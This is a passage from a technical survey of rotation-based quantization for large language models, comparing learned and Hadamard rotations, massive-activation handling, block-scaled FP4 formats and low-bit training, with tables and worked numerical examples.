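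### A hundred random rotations

*SpinQuant* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the choice of rotation matters by quantizing LLaMA2-7B to W4A4 under 100 random rotations. Average accuracy over eight commonsense reasoning tests was 13 points higher with the best random orthogonal matrix than with the worst. Random Hadamard matrices mostly did better, but their scores still differed by up to 6 points.

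The next table shows mean accuracy with nearest rounding, and the figures after ± show the variation between runs. The unquantized model scores 66.9%.

| Bits | Random orthogonal | Random Hadamard | Learned, starting from Hadamard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights only | 62.5 ± 0.8 | 62.4 ± 1.0 | 64.6 ± 0.3 |
| W4A4 | 49.4 ± 2.8 | 59.0 ± 1.0 | 61.8 ± 0.4 |
| W4A4KV4 | 48.3 ± 2.7 | 58.7 ± 1.0 | 61.5 ± 0.3 |

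Random orthogonal and Hadamard matrices do equally well when only the weights are quantized to 4 bits. When the activations are also quantized to 4 bits, Hadamard matrices do better by about 10 points, probably because activations have much larger outliers than weights, and a Hadamard matrix spreads these more evenly.

Learning the rotation also makes the choice of starting matrix nearly irrelevant. Learned rotations reached 61.6% at W4A4 when they started from a random orthogonal matrix instead of a Hadamard matrix.

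### What SpinQuant learns

SpinQuant uses the rotations R1 to R4 of the previous section, without QuaRot's extra rotation across attention heads. It learns the two fused rotations, R1 for the residual stream and a separate R2 in every layer for the values within each head. Liu and colleagues keep fast Hadamard matrices for the online rotations, R3 for queries and keys and R4 for the down projection's input.

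The method looks for the orthogonal matrices that minimize

L_Q(R₁, R₂ | W, X)

where L_Q is the cross-entropy of the quantized model, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token of the calibration text X. The original weights W stay frozen. R1 and R2 together have only about 0.26% as many entries as the model has weights.

Without rounding, this loss would be the same for every rotation, and there would be nothing to learn. A derivation in the appendix of *SpinQuant* shows what rounding changes. With Q for rounding, a single rotated layer computes Q(XR)Q(RᵀW). If R changes by a small amount dR, the output changes by

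X dR Q(RᵀW) + Q(XR) dRᵀ W

This treats rounding as if it had a slope of 1, the usual workaround for a function whose true slope is zero almost everywhere. Without Q, the expression becomes X(dR Rᵀ + R dRᵀ)W. The sum in parentheses is zero because RRᵀ must remain the identity matrix. The gradient therefore comes entirely from rounding errors in the weights and activations.

In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues round only the activations while learning the rotations, and apply GPTQ to the weights afterwards. They run 100 steps on 800 samples from WikiText, which takes about 30 minutes for LLaMA3-8B and 3.5 hours for LLaMA2-70B.

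### Cayley updates

An ordinary gradient step adds a small matrix to R, and the sum is usually no longer orthogonal. The fused rotations would then stop cancelling, and the full-precision model would change. SpinQuant instead uses Cayley updates, which multiply R by another orthogonal matrix:

R′ = (I − (α/2)Y)⁻¹ (I + (α/2)Y) R

Here α is the step size and Y is skew-symmetric, meaning that Yᵀ = −Y. If we write A for (α/2)Y, the transpose of (I − A)⁻¹(I + A) is (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹. These factors all commute, so the product of the matrix and its transpose is I, which is why R′ is orthogonal.

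Y comes from the matrix G, the direction in which the loss would fall fastest if the entries of R could change freely. When R is orthogonal,

Y = ½(GRᵀ − RGᵀ)

(*SpinQuant* defines G as the gradient itself. That points uphill, so the step then needs the opposite sign.)

Suppose R is the 2 by 2 identity matrix, α is 1, and the loss would fall if the upper right entry grew, so that G = [[0, 2], [0, 0]]. An ordinary step gives R + G = [[1, 2], [0, 1]], which turns the activation vector (5, 0) into (5, 10). It has more than doubled the vector's length. For the Cayley update, Y = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]], and the formula gives

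R′ = [[1, −0.5], [0.5, 1]]⁻¹ [[1, 0.5], [−0.5, 1]] = [[0.6, 0.8], [−0.8, 0.6]]

Both rows have length 1 and are at right angles. The vector (5, 0) becomes (3, 4), so its length stays 5.

Inverting a matrix with 4,096 rows at every step would be slow, so SpinQuant approximates the result by repeated multiplication. Each step takes about twice as long as an ordinary one.

### Accuracy at 4 bits

On LLaMA2-7B at W4A4KV4, SpinQuant scores 56.0% with only the fused rotations R1 and R2, and 64.0% with the online Hadamard rotations as well. SmoothQuant scores 39.0%, and the unquantized model scores 66.9%. The online rotations help this much because R1 doesn't change the activations inside each block, including the large values at the down projection. With 8-bit activations and an 8-bit cache, SpinQuant scores 65.8% with or without the online rotations.

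*SpinQuant* also reports a large gain from learning the rotations on Mistral-7B. The model scores 52.4% with random Hadamard matrices in all four places and 68.6% with learned R1 and R2, close to the unquantized 71.0%. This gain of 16.2 points looks suspicious because the same comparison gives gains of only 2.2 points on LLaMA-3.2 3B and 1.6 on LLaMA3-8B. The random Hadamard scores for Mistral, 52.7% with a 16-bit cache and 52.4% with a 4-bit one, are also identical to the scores the paper lists for learned rotations without the online ones, so one pair may have been copied from the other by mistake.

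The case for learning rotations is stronger on LLaMA3-70B because another group repeated the comparison. In *FlatQuant*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the public code for QuaRot and SpinQuant with 4-bit weights and activations. They averaged over six tests instead of eight, so the two columns have different baselines.

| Method | Weight rounding | Accuracy in *SpinQuant* | Accuracy in *FlatQuant* |
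|---|---|---|---|
| No quantization | none | 74.5% | 79.95% |
| QuaRot | Nearest | 41.5% | 35.36% |
| SpinQuant | Nearest | 70.1% | 65.66% |
| QuaRot | GPTQ | 65.4% | 70.45% |
| SpinQuant | GPTQ | 69.5% | 71.66% |

With nearest rounding, fixed Hadamard rotations fail badly on this model in both tests, but learned rotations prevent the failure. With GPTQ, the advantage of learned rotations shrinks to 4.1 points in one test and 1.2 in the other. A better way of rounding the weights can therefore provide much of the benefit of a better rotation, as it did for QuIP's 2-bit models.

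### Flatter weights or flatter activations

SpinQuant runs the whole model forwards and backwards at each step, which takes a lot of compute for large models. Later methods skip this and optimize a direct measure of how flat the numbers are.

*OptRot* (Gadhikar, Grazzi and Hensman, 2025) chooses rotations that minimize the sum of the fourth powers of the rotated weights. Rotation can't change the sum of the squares, and with that sum fixed, the fourth powers add up to less when the entries are more even. Their sum is therefore a smooth substitute for the largest entry. OptRot needs no calibration text, and a version that takes less compute uses only the 50 weight matrices with the largest loss.

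DartQuant, which Shao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DartQuant*, describe, does the same for activations with a function it calls the Whip loss:

Whip(x) = Σ_i exp(−|x_i|)

This function is steepest near zero, so minimizing it pushes small coordinates away from zero. Since a rotation preserves the vector's length, the large ones have to shrink. Three vectors of length 5 show how both targets behave.

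| Vector | Sum of squares | Sum of fourth powers | Whip loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 25 | 625 | 1.007 |
| (4, 3) | 25 | 337 | 0.068 |
| (3.54, 3.54) | 25 | 312.5 | 0.058 |

No single rotation can make every token's vector perfectly even. DartQuant aims for a uniform distribution, whose largest value is only 1.73 times its root mean square. The ratio is nearly 4 for 4,096 Gaussian values, which is roughly what a random rotation produces, so reaching a uniform distribution would cut the rounding step by more than half. DartQuant also tried kurtosis as a target, but it improved slowly because rotated activations are already close to Gaussian.

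DartQuant also replaces Cayley updates with ordinary gradient steps on an unrestricted matrix Z. Its rotation is the orthogonal factor in Z's QR decomposition, which writes any square matrix as an orthogonal matrix times a triangular one. In one test, 6 of these steps matched the result of 100 Cayley steps. Shao and colleagues report that learning the rotations of a 70-billion-parameter model took 0.91 GPU-hours, compared with 42.9 for SpinQuant.

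A rotation that is good for weights can be bad for activations. With 4-bit weights from GPTQ and unrounded activations, Llama-3.1-8B has a perplexity of 7.47 without rotation, 6.72 with QuaRot, 6.71 with SpinQuant and 6.64 with OptRot, compared with 6.24 at 16 bits. SpinQuant barely improves on QuaRot's random Hadamard matrix because it learned its rotations from activation errors. When activations are also quantized to 4 bits (W4A4), OptRot does worse than SpinQuant and often worse than QuaRot. Gadhikar and colleagues suspect that activation outliers dominate at that precision and that flattening the weights further makes those outliers worse.

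Small changes to the target can also matter a lot. Taking the square root of each matrix's sum of fourth powers brings OptRot's target closer to the theoretical bound on the rounding error. This change slightly helped Llama-3.2-1B, but it raised Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity to 8.37, which is worse than with no rotation.

### General invertible maps

A layer's output stays the same for any invertible matrix P, orthogonal or not, because XW = (XP)(P⁻¹W). FlatQuant learns such a matrix for the input of each group of linear layers. P can stretch some directions and shrink others, so rotations and channel scalings are both special cases of it.

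However, general maps can distort lengths and angles, as *ButterflyQuant* (2025) points out. If rounding adds an error e to XP, the output error is eP⁻¹W, and P⁻¹ can make e longer, which the inverse of a rotation never does. A general map also doesn't commute with RMSNorm, so FlatQuant has to apply it online, after the normalization. But this lets each layer have its own map, whereas SpinQuant has to use the same R1 throughout the network.

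FlatQuant builds each large online map from two small matrices to reduce computation. For 4,096 channels, it arranges the activation vector as a 64 by 64 table and multiplies it by one 64 by 64 matrix on the left and another on the right. Together, the maps add 2.61% to the computation of LLaMA2-7B. FlatQuant trains the maps, along with channel scales and clipping thresholds, one transformer block at a time to keep the quantized block's output close to the original.

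With nearest rounding, FlatQuant scores 79.01% on LLaMA3-70B, compared with 79.95% for the unquantized model and 71.66% for SpinQuant with GPTQ. But the general maps may not be the reason. Sun and colleagues switched on the learned parts separately on LLaMA3-8B, again with nearest rounding. The table also includes their SpinQuant result for the same model.

| What the method learns | Perplexity | Accuracy |
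|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,266.60 | 30.99% |
| Maps | 8.50 | 66.82% |
| Maps and scales | 7.95 | 67.08% |
| Maps and clipping | 7.11 | 70.72% |
| Maps, scales and clipping | 6.98 | 71.23% |
| SpinQuant's rotations | 7.96 | 66.98% |
| No quantization | 6.14 | 73.23% |

FlatQuant's maps alone do no better than SpinQuant's learned rotations, even with a separate map for each layer input. Most of FlatQuant's lead comes from learning clipping thresholds, which SpinQuant doesn't do. In SpinQuant's own tests, a fixed clipping threshold made little difference, so the gain seems to come from learning the thresholds for each layer. A fair test of general maps against rotations would use the same clipping for both.

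### Current results

*ThinQuant* (Makni, Lucas and Mazumder, September 2026) contains one of the newest comparisons. The table shows WikiText perplexity at W4A4KV4, with the weights quantized using GPTQ.

| Model | FP16 | DartQuant | ThinQuant | SpinQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.47 | 6.33 | 6.18 | 6.12 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 3.32 | 3.91 | 3.91 | 3.85 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 6.14 | 8.22 | 7.91 | 7.67 |
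| LLaMA3-70B | 2.86 | 7.55 | 5.63 | 5.05 |

SpinQuant, the oldest of the three, still has the lowest perplexity on every model here. It also takes the most GPU time. For LLaMA3-70B it took 16.7 GPU-hours, compared with 111 minutes for DartQuant and 12 minutes for ThinQuant.

ThinQuant is fast because it learns from very few activation vectors. It draws 8,192 random directions, finds the activation vector that extends furthest along each one, and keeps the vectors it finds most often. For R1, it keeps two per layer plus one, or 161 for a 70-billion-parameter model, whereas DartQuant uses millions. The target depends only on where the rotation sends these vectors, so ThinQuant optimizes a matrix with at most 161 columns instead of 8,192. It fills in the rest of the rotation with a random Hadamard matrix.

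This makes it practical to learn a rotation for Llama-3.1-405B, which took about two hours on one GPU. At W4A4 with GPTQ, the learned rotation lowered perplexity from QuaRot's 5.82 to 3.10. With GPTAQ, a newer version of GPTQ, it lowered perplexity from 3.48 to 2.97. The unquantized model has a perplexity of 1.44, so a large gap remains even at this size.

The differences are smaller for Qwen3 models when only the weights are quantized to 4 bits. In Gadhikar and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B scores 67.4% at 16 bits. With 4-bit weights, it scores 65.98% without rotation and between 66.5% and 66.8% with QuaRot, SpinQuant or OptRot.

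The ranking of methods depends heavily on who runs the tests. For LLaMA3-70B at W4A4KV4, Shao and colleagues report an average accuracy of 69.05% for DartQuant and 64.76% for SpinQuant, while Makni and colleagues report 58.64% for DartQuant and 67.87% for SpinQuant. Both groups averaged nine tests and list the same unquantized score, 72.70%. Their 10-point disagreement about DartQuant is larger than most differences between methods, so small leads in papers that introduce a new method deserve little trust.

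FlatQuant has also done well in other groups' tests. *SERQ* (2026), which proposes a different kind of method, found it more accurate than SpinQuant, OSTQuant, QuaRot and DuQuant, another rotation method. Giving each layer its own rotation also seems to help. *ReSpinQuant* (2026) does this by fusing most of each rotation into the weights and computing only a small correction online. It reports better perplexity and accuracy than SpinQuant at W4A4KV4 on five Llama models.

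### The model, the grid or the calibration text

A rotation might work well because it suits the model's activations, the rounding grid or the text used to learn it. The criterion for a good rotation depends on the grid. Jokar contrasts low-bit hardware, where coordinates share a scale, with older compression methods such as JPEG, which can use more bits for some coordinates than for others. For Gaussian data and fine grids, the error depends on the product of the coordinates' variances when bits can be allocated freely, and on the largest variance when all coordinates share one scale.

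Suppose two uncorrelated channels have variances of 1.9 and 0.1. Rotating by 45 degrees makes both variances 1. This lowers the largest variance from 1.9 to 1, which helps if the coordinates share a scale, but it raises the product of the variances from 0.19 to 1, which hurts if bits can be allocated freely. If each coordinate had its own scale and the same number of bits, the error would depend on the sum of the variances, which stays at 2 under any rotation, so every rotation would do equally well.

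How well a rotation works also depends on the details of the grid. With MXFP4, rotating within each block helps, but Jokar reports, without explaining why, that a fixed rotation across all channels does serious damage. Learned rotations can also adapt to a particular way of rounding. When Liu and colleagues included nearest rounding of the weights in the training loss but then used GPTQ, LLaMA2-7B's accuracy at W4A4 fell from 64.1% to 61.0%. *Activation Denoising* (2026) learns a new rotation for each model and bit width.

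The calibration text also affects learned rotations. Shao and colleagues learned rotations for LLaMA2-13B end to end, as SpinQuant does, from three text collections and tested each rotation on all three. One of the collections, PTB, is older newspaper text that these models predict poorly.

| Perplexity on | No quantization | Calibrated on WikiText | Calibrated on PTB | Calibrated on C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
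| WikiText | 4.88 | 5.21 | 5.33 | 5.33 |
| PTB | 50.94 | 58.39 | 49.14 | 60.59 |
| C4 | 6.73 | 7.40 | 7.41 | 7.32 |

After calibration on PTB, the quantized model predicts PTB better than the original does. The rotation can affect the output only through rounding errors, so training must have changed those errors in a way that helps on this kind of text. DartQuant's training objective doesn't use the model's predictions, and its perplexity on PTB stays between 58.2 and 58.5 for all three calibration texts. Switching the calibration text between WikiText and C4 has little effect with either method. SpinQuant's average accuracy on LLaMA2-7B was 64.0% with WikiText and 64.3% with C4, so fitting the calibration text can't explain most of its gain over random rotations.

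Fitting a rotation to the training loss can still hurt the model's other abilities. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* trained a SpinQuant-style rotation for Qwen3-1.7B. The rotation lowered perplexity from 10.86 to 10.62 but reduced scores on two retrieval tests by 0.036 and 0.029, with error ranges that exclude zero.

Learning seems to adapt the rotation to only a small part of the model. Without rotation, the output signal of LLaMA2-7B at W4A4 had about half the power of the quantization error. A random rotation raised that ratio to 1.2, and a learned one raised it to 4.8. But when Liu and colleagues measured each layer separately, they found that learning had greatly improved only a few, left most about the same and made one worse. They suggest that the learned rotation mainly helps the layers that affect the output most.

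Makni and colleagues found a similar concentration among activation vectors. In LLaMA3-8B, a single vector reached furthest along 88% of the random directions they tried, and in Llama-3.1-405B, one vector did so along 22%. A vector has to be far longer than nearly all the others to reach furthest that often, so much of a learned rotation's advantage may come from how it spreads a few extreme vectors.

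## When do rotations fail to remove outliers?

At 4 bits, rotation works badly for the few tokens whose vectors consist almost entirely of one or two massive activations. It can also be useless or harmful when each small block of values already has its own scale, as in the 4-bit formats that recent chips support.

### A few tokens decide the result

*DFRot* (Xiang and Zhang, 2024) traced the advantage of Hadamard over random rotations of the residual stream to tokens with massive activations. Both rotations reduced the rounding error on ordinary tokens by about the same amount. On tokens with massive activations, the Hadamard rotation barely reduced the error, while the random one greatly increased it.

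Xiang and Zhang then kept only these tokens, often fewer than one in a thousand, in FP16 and rounded the rest as before. The table shows WikiText perplexity at W4A4KV4.

| Model | Random orthogonal | Same, massive tokens in FP16 | Hadamard | Same, massive tokens in FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 7.96 | 6.17 | 6.27 | 6.17 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 6.00 | 5.38 | 5.51 | 5.40 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 10.54 | 7.83 | 8.20 | 7.82 |

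The gap between the two rotations disappears. Even with a Hadamard matrix, the massive tokens cost LLaMA3-8B about 0.4 points of perplexity.

A rough calculation shows why a random rotation increases the quantization error for these tokens. Take a normalized vector with 4,096 coordinates, one of which holds 99.9% of the squared length. Without rotation, INT4 stores that coordinate exactly and rounds the others to zero, so the squared error is 0.1% of the squared length. A Hadamard rotation makes every coordinate nearly 1 or −1. These values all lie near the ends of the grid, so the error is still only a few tenths of a percent. A random orthogonal matrix spreads the large coordinate across 4,096 values that look Gaussian, and rounding them gives an error of about 2.5%. This error is far larger than the 0.1% of the squared length that the other original coordinates held.

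### Two clusters and an empty middle

The largest massive activations occur at the input to the down projection, where the model must compute the Hadamard rotation online. To see what happens there, take the earlier example vector and move the 70 to second place: x = (1, 70, −2, 1.5). The second row of the Hadamard matrix is ½ times (1, −1, 1, −1), so the rotated vector is

(35.25, −36.25, 35.75, −32.75)

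The coordinates form two clusters, one near 35 and one near −35. Suppose the 4-bit grid has an offset, so that its 16 values run from the smallest coordinate to the largest. The step is then 72/15 = 4.8, and the four coordinates use only three of the 16 values. The differences within each cluster, which encode everything in the vector except the 70, are smaller than one step.

Gim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SignRot*, worked out when this happens. A value M contributes M/√d or −M/√d to each rotated coordinate, while the other channels add roughly Gaussian noise with a variance of 1/d times the sum of their squares. Two equally common Gaussians with the same spread have separate peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. This gives the condition

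M² > Σ x_i², summed over all the other channels

So a single channel must hold more than half of the squared length of a token's vector. In the first layer with massive activations, that channel held between 87% and 99.9% of it in every model examined.

In the LLaMA2-7B example, the down projection has 11,008 input channels and M is 1,510, about 26 times the threshold of 58. The clusters lie near 14.4 and −14.4, each with a standard deviation of about 0.55. If the noise is Gaussian, a 16-value grid over the full range has a step of about 2.2. The activations in each cluster then round to about three grid values, and about ten values in the middle go unused.

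QuaRot's random signs don't prevent this, because flipping a channel's sign before the rotation swaps the two clusters without merging them.

Several massive activations in one token cause a different problem, because rotation can add them together. For example, rotating the vector (70, 60, 1, −2) can give (64.5, 6.5, 65.5, 3.5), which lowers the largest value only from 70 to 65.5. Random signs make it less likely that many moderately large values will add up in the same coordinate, but two dominant values will always add up in some coordinates.

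### Better rotations, scales and signs

DFRot refines the residual-stream rotation, R1, to suit both ordinary and massive tokens. It starts from a Hadamard matrix and alternates between rounding the rotated activations and finding the rotation that brings the original activations closest to the rounded ones. The second step is an orthogonal Procrustes problem, which can be solved exactly with a singular value decomposition. After 100 rounds on a single text of 2,048 tokens, the method fuses the final rotation into the weights as usual.

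The massive tokens are so rare that they would barely affect an ordinary average, so DFRot multiplies their squared error by γ². Values of γ between 50 and 200 worked well. LLaMA2-13B got worse with γ = 1, but fitting only the massive tokens harmed the ordinary ones.

On LLaMA3-70B at W4A4KV4, DFRot lowered perplexity from 6.02 to 5.03, but on LLaMA2-70B perplexity rose from 3.92 to 4.02. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters gained 0.25 to 0.73 points but stayed 5 to 11 points below their unquantized scores.

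DFRot leaves the online rotation before the down projection unchanged. A refined matrix there would no longer have the Hadamard structure, and multiplying by it would cost as much as a large linear layer. Czakó, Kertész and Szénási (2025), in *SmoothRot*, instead shrink the massive activations before the rotation. If h is the input to the down projection, the layer computes

hW_down = (h diag(s)⁻¹ H)(Hᵀ diag(s) W_down)

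As in SmoothQuant+, the up projection's weights absorb the division by s. Scaling alone would leave a few rows of W_down with very large values, but here Hᵀ spreads those values across all the rows. In LLaMA2-7B, activations that had exceeded 1,000 fell below 0.5, more than 30 times smaller than with rotation alone.

With weights rounded to the nearest value, SmoothRot lowered W4A4KV4 perplexity from 8.33 to 7.51 for LLaMA2-7B, from 9.83 to 9.48 for LLaMA3.1-8B, and from 6.41 to 6.19 for Mistral-7B. These reductions closed 10% to 29% of the gap to FP16. The exact calibration text matters little. LLaMA2-7B still reached a perplexity of 7.75 when the scales were calibrated on random tokens.

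However, the gain disappeared when Czakó and colleagues used GPTQ for the weights. LLaMA2-7B's perplexity stayed at 6.11, and the other two models got slightly worse. With SpinQuant's learned rotations, scaling raised LLaMA2-7B's perplexity from 6.32 to 6.47. Czakó and colleagues suggest learning the rotations after smoothing, but they did not try this.

SignRot keeps the size of the massive activation and merges the two clusters. It finds the channel with the largest activation in one calibration pass, looks up that channel's row in the Hadamard matrix, and flips the sign of every rotated coordinate where the row is negative. The example vector becomes

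(35.25, 36.25, 35.75, 32.75)

A grid with an offset now has to cover only the 3.5 between the smallest and largest values, so its step falls from 4.8 to 0.23 and the squared error falls from 1.94 to about 0.006. This four-coordinate example exaggerates the benefit, but the step would still become between seven and eight times finer in the LLaMA2-7B example. Without the offset, the grid would be centred on zero and gain nothing, because flipping signs does not change the largest magnitude.

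The flips are a rotation, so the weights can absorb their inverse. In a test on LLaMA2-7B, the flips added 0.4% to the total running time. *LightRot* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) had already used the same idea in a design for a specialized chip. The first row of the usual Hadamard matrix contains only plus signs, so LightRot reorders the channels to put the largest outlier on that row. In the 5% of channel groups with the worst outliers, this reordering reduced the range by a factor of 3.87 on average.

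Much of SignRot's gain comes from adding an offset to the activation grid. In Gim and colleagues' tests on LLaMA3-70B, the offset lowered QuaRot's perplexity from 6.60 to 6.16, and also adjusting the signs lowered it to 5.88. The next table compares the three remedies at W4A4KV4, all using GPTQ weights. Each row starts from the research group's own QuaRot result with Hadamard rotations.

| Method | What it changes | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA3-70B |
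|---|---|---|---|
| DFRot | Rotation of the residual stream | 6.27 to 6.25 | 6.02 to 5.03 |
| SmoothRot | Scales before the down projection's rotation | 6.11 to 6.11 | not reported |
| SignRot | Signs after the down projection's rotation | 6.06 to 6.05 | 6.16 to 5.88 |

None of them helps LLaMA2-7B much once GPTQ rounds the weights. DFRot's large gain on LLaMA3-70B suggests that massive tokens in the residual stream hurt this model more than the clusters at the down projection do, although the two groups' setups differ.

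SignRot can also improve learned rotations. On LLaMA3-70B, adding it to SpinQuant lowered perplexity from 6.38 to 5.45 and raised average accuracy from 71.15% to 73.52%. Gim and colleagues tuned the clipping thresholds for SignRot, which may explain part of this improvement. Adding it to DartQuant lowered perplexity only from 4.93 to 4.86 and slightly reduced accuracy. The method assumes that one channel dominates in every affected token, which is not true in some later layers.

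### When every block has its own scale

Recent chips can multiply 4-bit floating-point (FP4) numbers, which have a sign and a magnitude of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. In the MXFP4 format, each block of 32 neighbouring values shares a scale that must be a power of two. NVIDIA's NVFP4 format uses blocks of 16 and stores each block's scale as an 8-bit floating-point number, with one more scale for the whole tensor.

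In MXFP4, one huge value reduces the precision of at most the 31 other values in its block. A rotation across all channels spreads that value into every block, which can raise the total error.

The table gives the approximate total squared error after INT4 rounding for the earlier vector, which has 4,095 standard Gaussian coordinates and one value of 100.

| | One scale for the vector | One scale per 32 values | One scale per 16 values |
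|---|---|---|---|
| Not rotated | 4,095 | 70 | 45 |
| Hadamard rotation of all coordinates | 190 | 90 | 75 |

Rotation reduces the error with a single scale, but increases it by almost a third with blocks of 32 and by about two thirds with blocks of 16. Real activations have more outliers than this vector, so the block size at which rotation starts to increase the error depends on the model.

Tests on real models show the same reversal. In *GyRot*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) quantized LLaMA3-8B with different group sizes. Rotation clearly helped when groups were large. When groups were small, it made perplexity worse with nearest rounding and brought little or no improvement with GPTQ.

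Egiazarian, Castro and colleagues (2025) found in *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* that Hadamard rotations reduce the error in MXFP4 but increase the error per group in NVFP4. With nearest rounding, NVFP4 has a lower error than MXFP4 because its groups are smaller and it preserves outliers better. Their method, MR-GPTQ, includes a version that rotates NVFP4 anyway, in the hope that better-chosen scales and GPTQ's corrections will offset the added error. MR-GPTQ rotates each block of channels separately, so an outlier cannot spread beyond its block.

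### How block rotations spread outliers

Rotating blocks of b channels instead of all d is also cheaper, because the fast Hadamard transform then takes log₂ b rounds instead of log₂ d. The drawback is that each outlier has fewer coordinates to spread over. Sanjeet, Colbert and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Limits of Block Rotations in Post-Training Quantization*, derived bounds on how well this works. They measure how a vector's size is distributed with

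δ = Σ|x_i| / (d · max|x_i|)

which ranges from 1/d, when only one coordinate is nonzero, to 1, when all have the same magnitude. Each coordinate after a full Hadamard rotation is a sum of the values ±x_i, divided by √d. It therefore cannot exceed Σ|x_i|/√d, which gives

max|xR| ≤ δ√d · max|x_i|

A Hadamard rotation always reduces the largest magnitude in a vector if δ is below 1/√d, which is 0.5 for four entries. For (1, 70, −2, 1.5), δ is 0.27, and the upper bound on the largest magnitude after rotation is 37.25, close to the actual 36.25. For (70, 60, 1, −2), δ is 0.475, and the bound of 66.5 guarantees only a small reduction from 70.

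The condition on δ is sufficient but not necessary for rotation to reduce a token's largest value. In Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, many tokens had a δ above 1/√d at the down projection, yet rotation reduced the largest value for every token in the sample. The reduction still tended to be greater for tokens with a lower δ.

With block rotations, the same argument applies to each block, so the bound is the largest block sum of |x_i| divided by √b. Two outliers in the same block are especially bad. Rotating (70, 60) and (1, −2) as separate blocks of two gives (91.9, 7.1) and (−0.7, 2.1), which raises the maximum from 70 to 91.9. Reordering the channels into (70, 1) and (60, −2) before rotating gives (50.2, 48.8) and (41.0, 43.8).

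Sanjeet and colleagues use an algorithm called MassDiff to find such an order. It takes channels from largest to smallest average magnitude on calibration text and assigns each to whichever block with room left has the lowest total. Reordering adds no computation at run time, even at the down projection. Unlike a rotation, it gives the same result before or after the nonlinear function there, so the weights can include it.

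With blocks of 32, MassDiff reduced the 4-bit rounding error of a token's activations by 37.5% to 40.5% on average at the down projections of four models. An older method that assigns channels to blocks in a zigzag order reduced it by 21% to 36%. Both methods calculated a new order for every token in this test, but a deployed model has to use one fixed order.

Perplexity also improved greatly in tests with a fixed order. The next table varies only the block size at the down projection, for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with INT4 weights and activations. Without quantization, the model's perplexity is 11.8.

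| Channels per block | 16 | 32 | 128 | 512 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 35.8 | 25.4 | 20.4 | 17.5 | 16.1 |
| MassDiff order | 18.2 | 16.9 | 15.9 | 16.1 | 16.1 |

With MassDiff, rotating blocks of 128 channels works as well as rotating all channels together. Channel order matters much less when the number format already has block scales. Sanjeet and colleagues tested two quantized versions of Llama3-8B. One used only rotations of 32 channels, and the other combined full rotations of the residual stream with MassDiff at the down projection. With INT4, the first had a perplexity of about 100 and the second 8.5. With MXFP4, both had a perplexity of 7.4, compared with 6.5 for the unquantized model.

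### Choosing the width of the rotation

LightRot and GyRot, from the same research group, try to combine rotations with group scales. LightRot rotates channels in groups of 128 and gives each group its own scale and offset. On LLaMA3-8B, local rotation helped only when each group had its own scale. With one scale per token, switching from full to local rotation raised perplexity from 7.93 to 11.13. With group scales, the same switch lowered it from 7.30 to 7.12, and putting the largest outlier on the all-plus row of the rotation matrix lowered it further to 6.98.

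GyRot separates the width of the rotation from the size of the scale groups. The following perplexities are for LLaMA3-8B at W4A4KV4, with 32 channels per scale.

| Channels rotated together | 32 | 128 | 512 | 1,024 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30.12 | 7.41 | 6.89 | 6.91 | 7.04 |

Rotating 512 or 1,024 channels at a time works best. Wider rotations spread outliers into too many groups, while the narrowest rotations leave large differences between groups.

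GyRot also extends LightRot's use of the all-plus row to Hadamard rows whose signs are constant within each group. In the 4 by 4 matrix with groups of two, the third row, (1, 1, −1, −1), is an example. If the 70 is in third place, as in (1, −2, 70, 1.5), the rotated vector is (35.25, 35.75, −36.25, −32.75). The values still form two clusters, but each cluster now fills its own group, so an offset can remove it. A rotation of 1,024 channels with groups of 32 has 32 such rows, so it can handle 32 outlier channels.

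GyRot is more complex than LightRot but not more accurate as long as the scales and offsets have 16 bits. With groups of 32, GyRot then has a perplexity of 6.81 and LightRot 6.80. Reducing the scales and offsets to 8 bits raises LightRot's perplexity to 30.12 but GyRot's only to 6.91. GyRot's gain is therefore mainly in hardware efficiency. Kim and colleagues designed a chip to exploit it, because current graphics processors apply group scales in floating point anyway.

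### Rotations during training

Low-bit training rounds gradients as well as weights and activations. For each linear layer, it multiplies matrices to compute the output XW, the weight gradient and the activation gradient. A Hadamard rotation applied to both matrices in a multiplication cancels out only if it acts along the dimension being summed over. For the output, the sum runs over input channels, so the rotation spreads outlier channels as it does at inference. For the weight gradient, the sum runs over tokens, so the rotation mixes values within each channel and doesn't spread outlier channels across the others.

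Mixing tokens does not spread an outlier channel, because the channel is large at every token. If a channel has the value 64 at four tokens, a Hadamard rotation across those tokens turns those values into (128, 0, 0, 0). Kim, Khodamoradi and colleagues (2026), in *AdaHOP*, found outlier channels in the activations for 192 of the 224 weight gradients in Llama3.1-8B. In 155 of those cases, the standard rotation is largely ineffective or harmful. In the other 37, the gradients have outlier tokens that the rotation can spread, but it still helps only partly.

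Earlier training methods apply rotations according to a fixed plan. Quartet uses fixed Hadamard transforms in the forward pass and randomized ones in the backward pass. HALO places its rotations based on the observation that activations often have outlier channels and gradients often have outlier tokens. But the counts in *AdaHOP* imply that only 38 of the 224 gradient matrices in Llama3.1-8B had outlier tokens, while 119 had outlier channels and 67 had neither.

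AdaHOP therefore checks the outlier pattern in each multiplication during the first 30 training steps. Where the rotation fits the outliers, it uses only the rotation. Elsewhere it also multiplies the 64 most extreme rows or columns in 16 bits, much as LLM.int8() does at inference. Llama3.1-8B, trained from scratch in MXFP4 on 160 billion tokens, averaged 61.63% on four tests with AdaHOP and 60.37% with HALO. Training in 16 bits gave 61.68%. Training with AdaHOP was 1.45 times as fast as training in 16 bits.

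Even a fixed rotation recovers most of the score lost to quantization. Llama3.2-1B averaged 37.96% after plain MXFP4 training, 51.70% with fixed Hadamard rotations and 52.76% in 16 bits.

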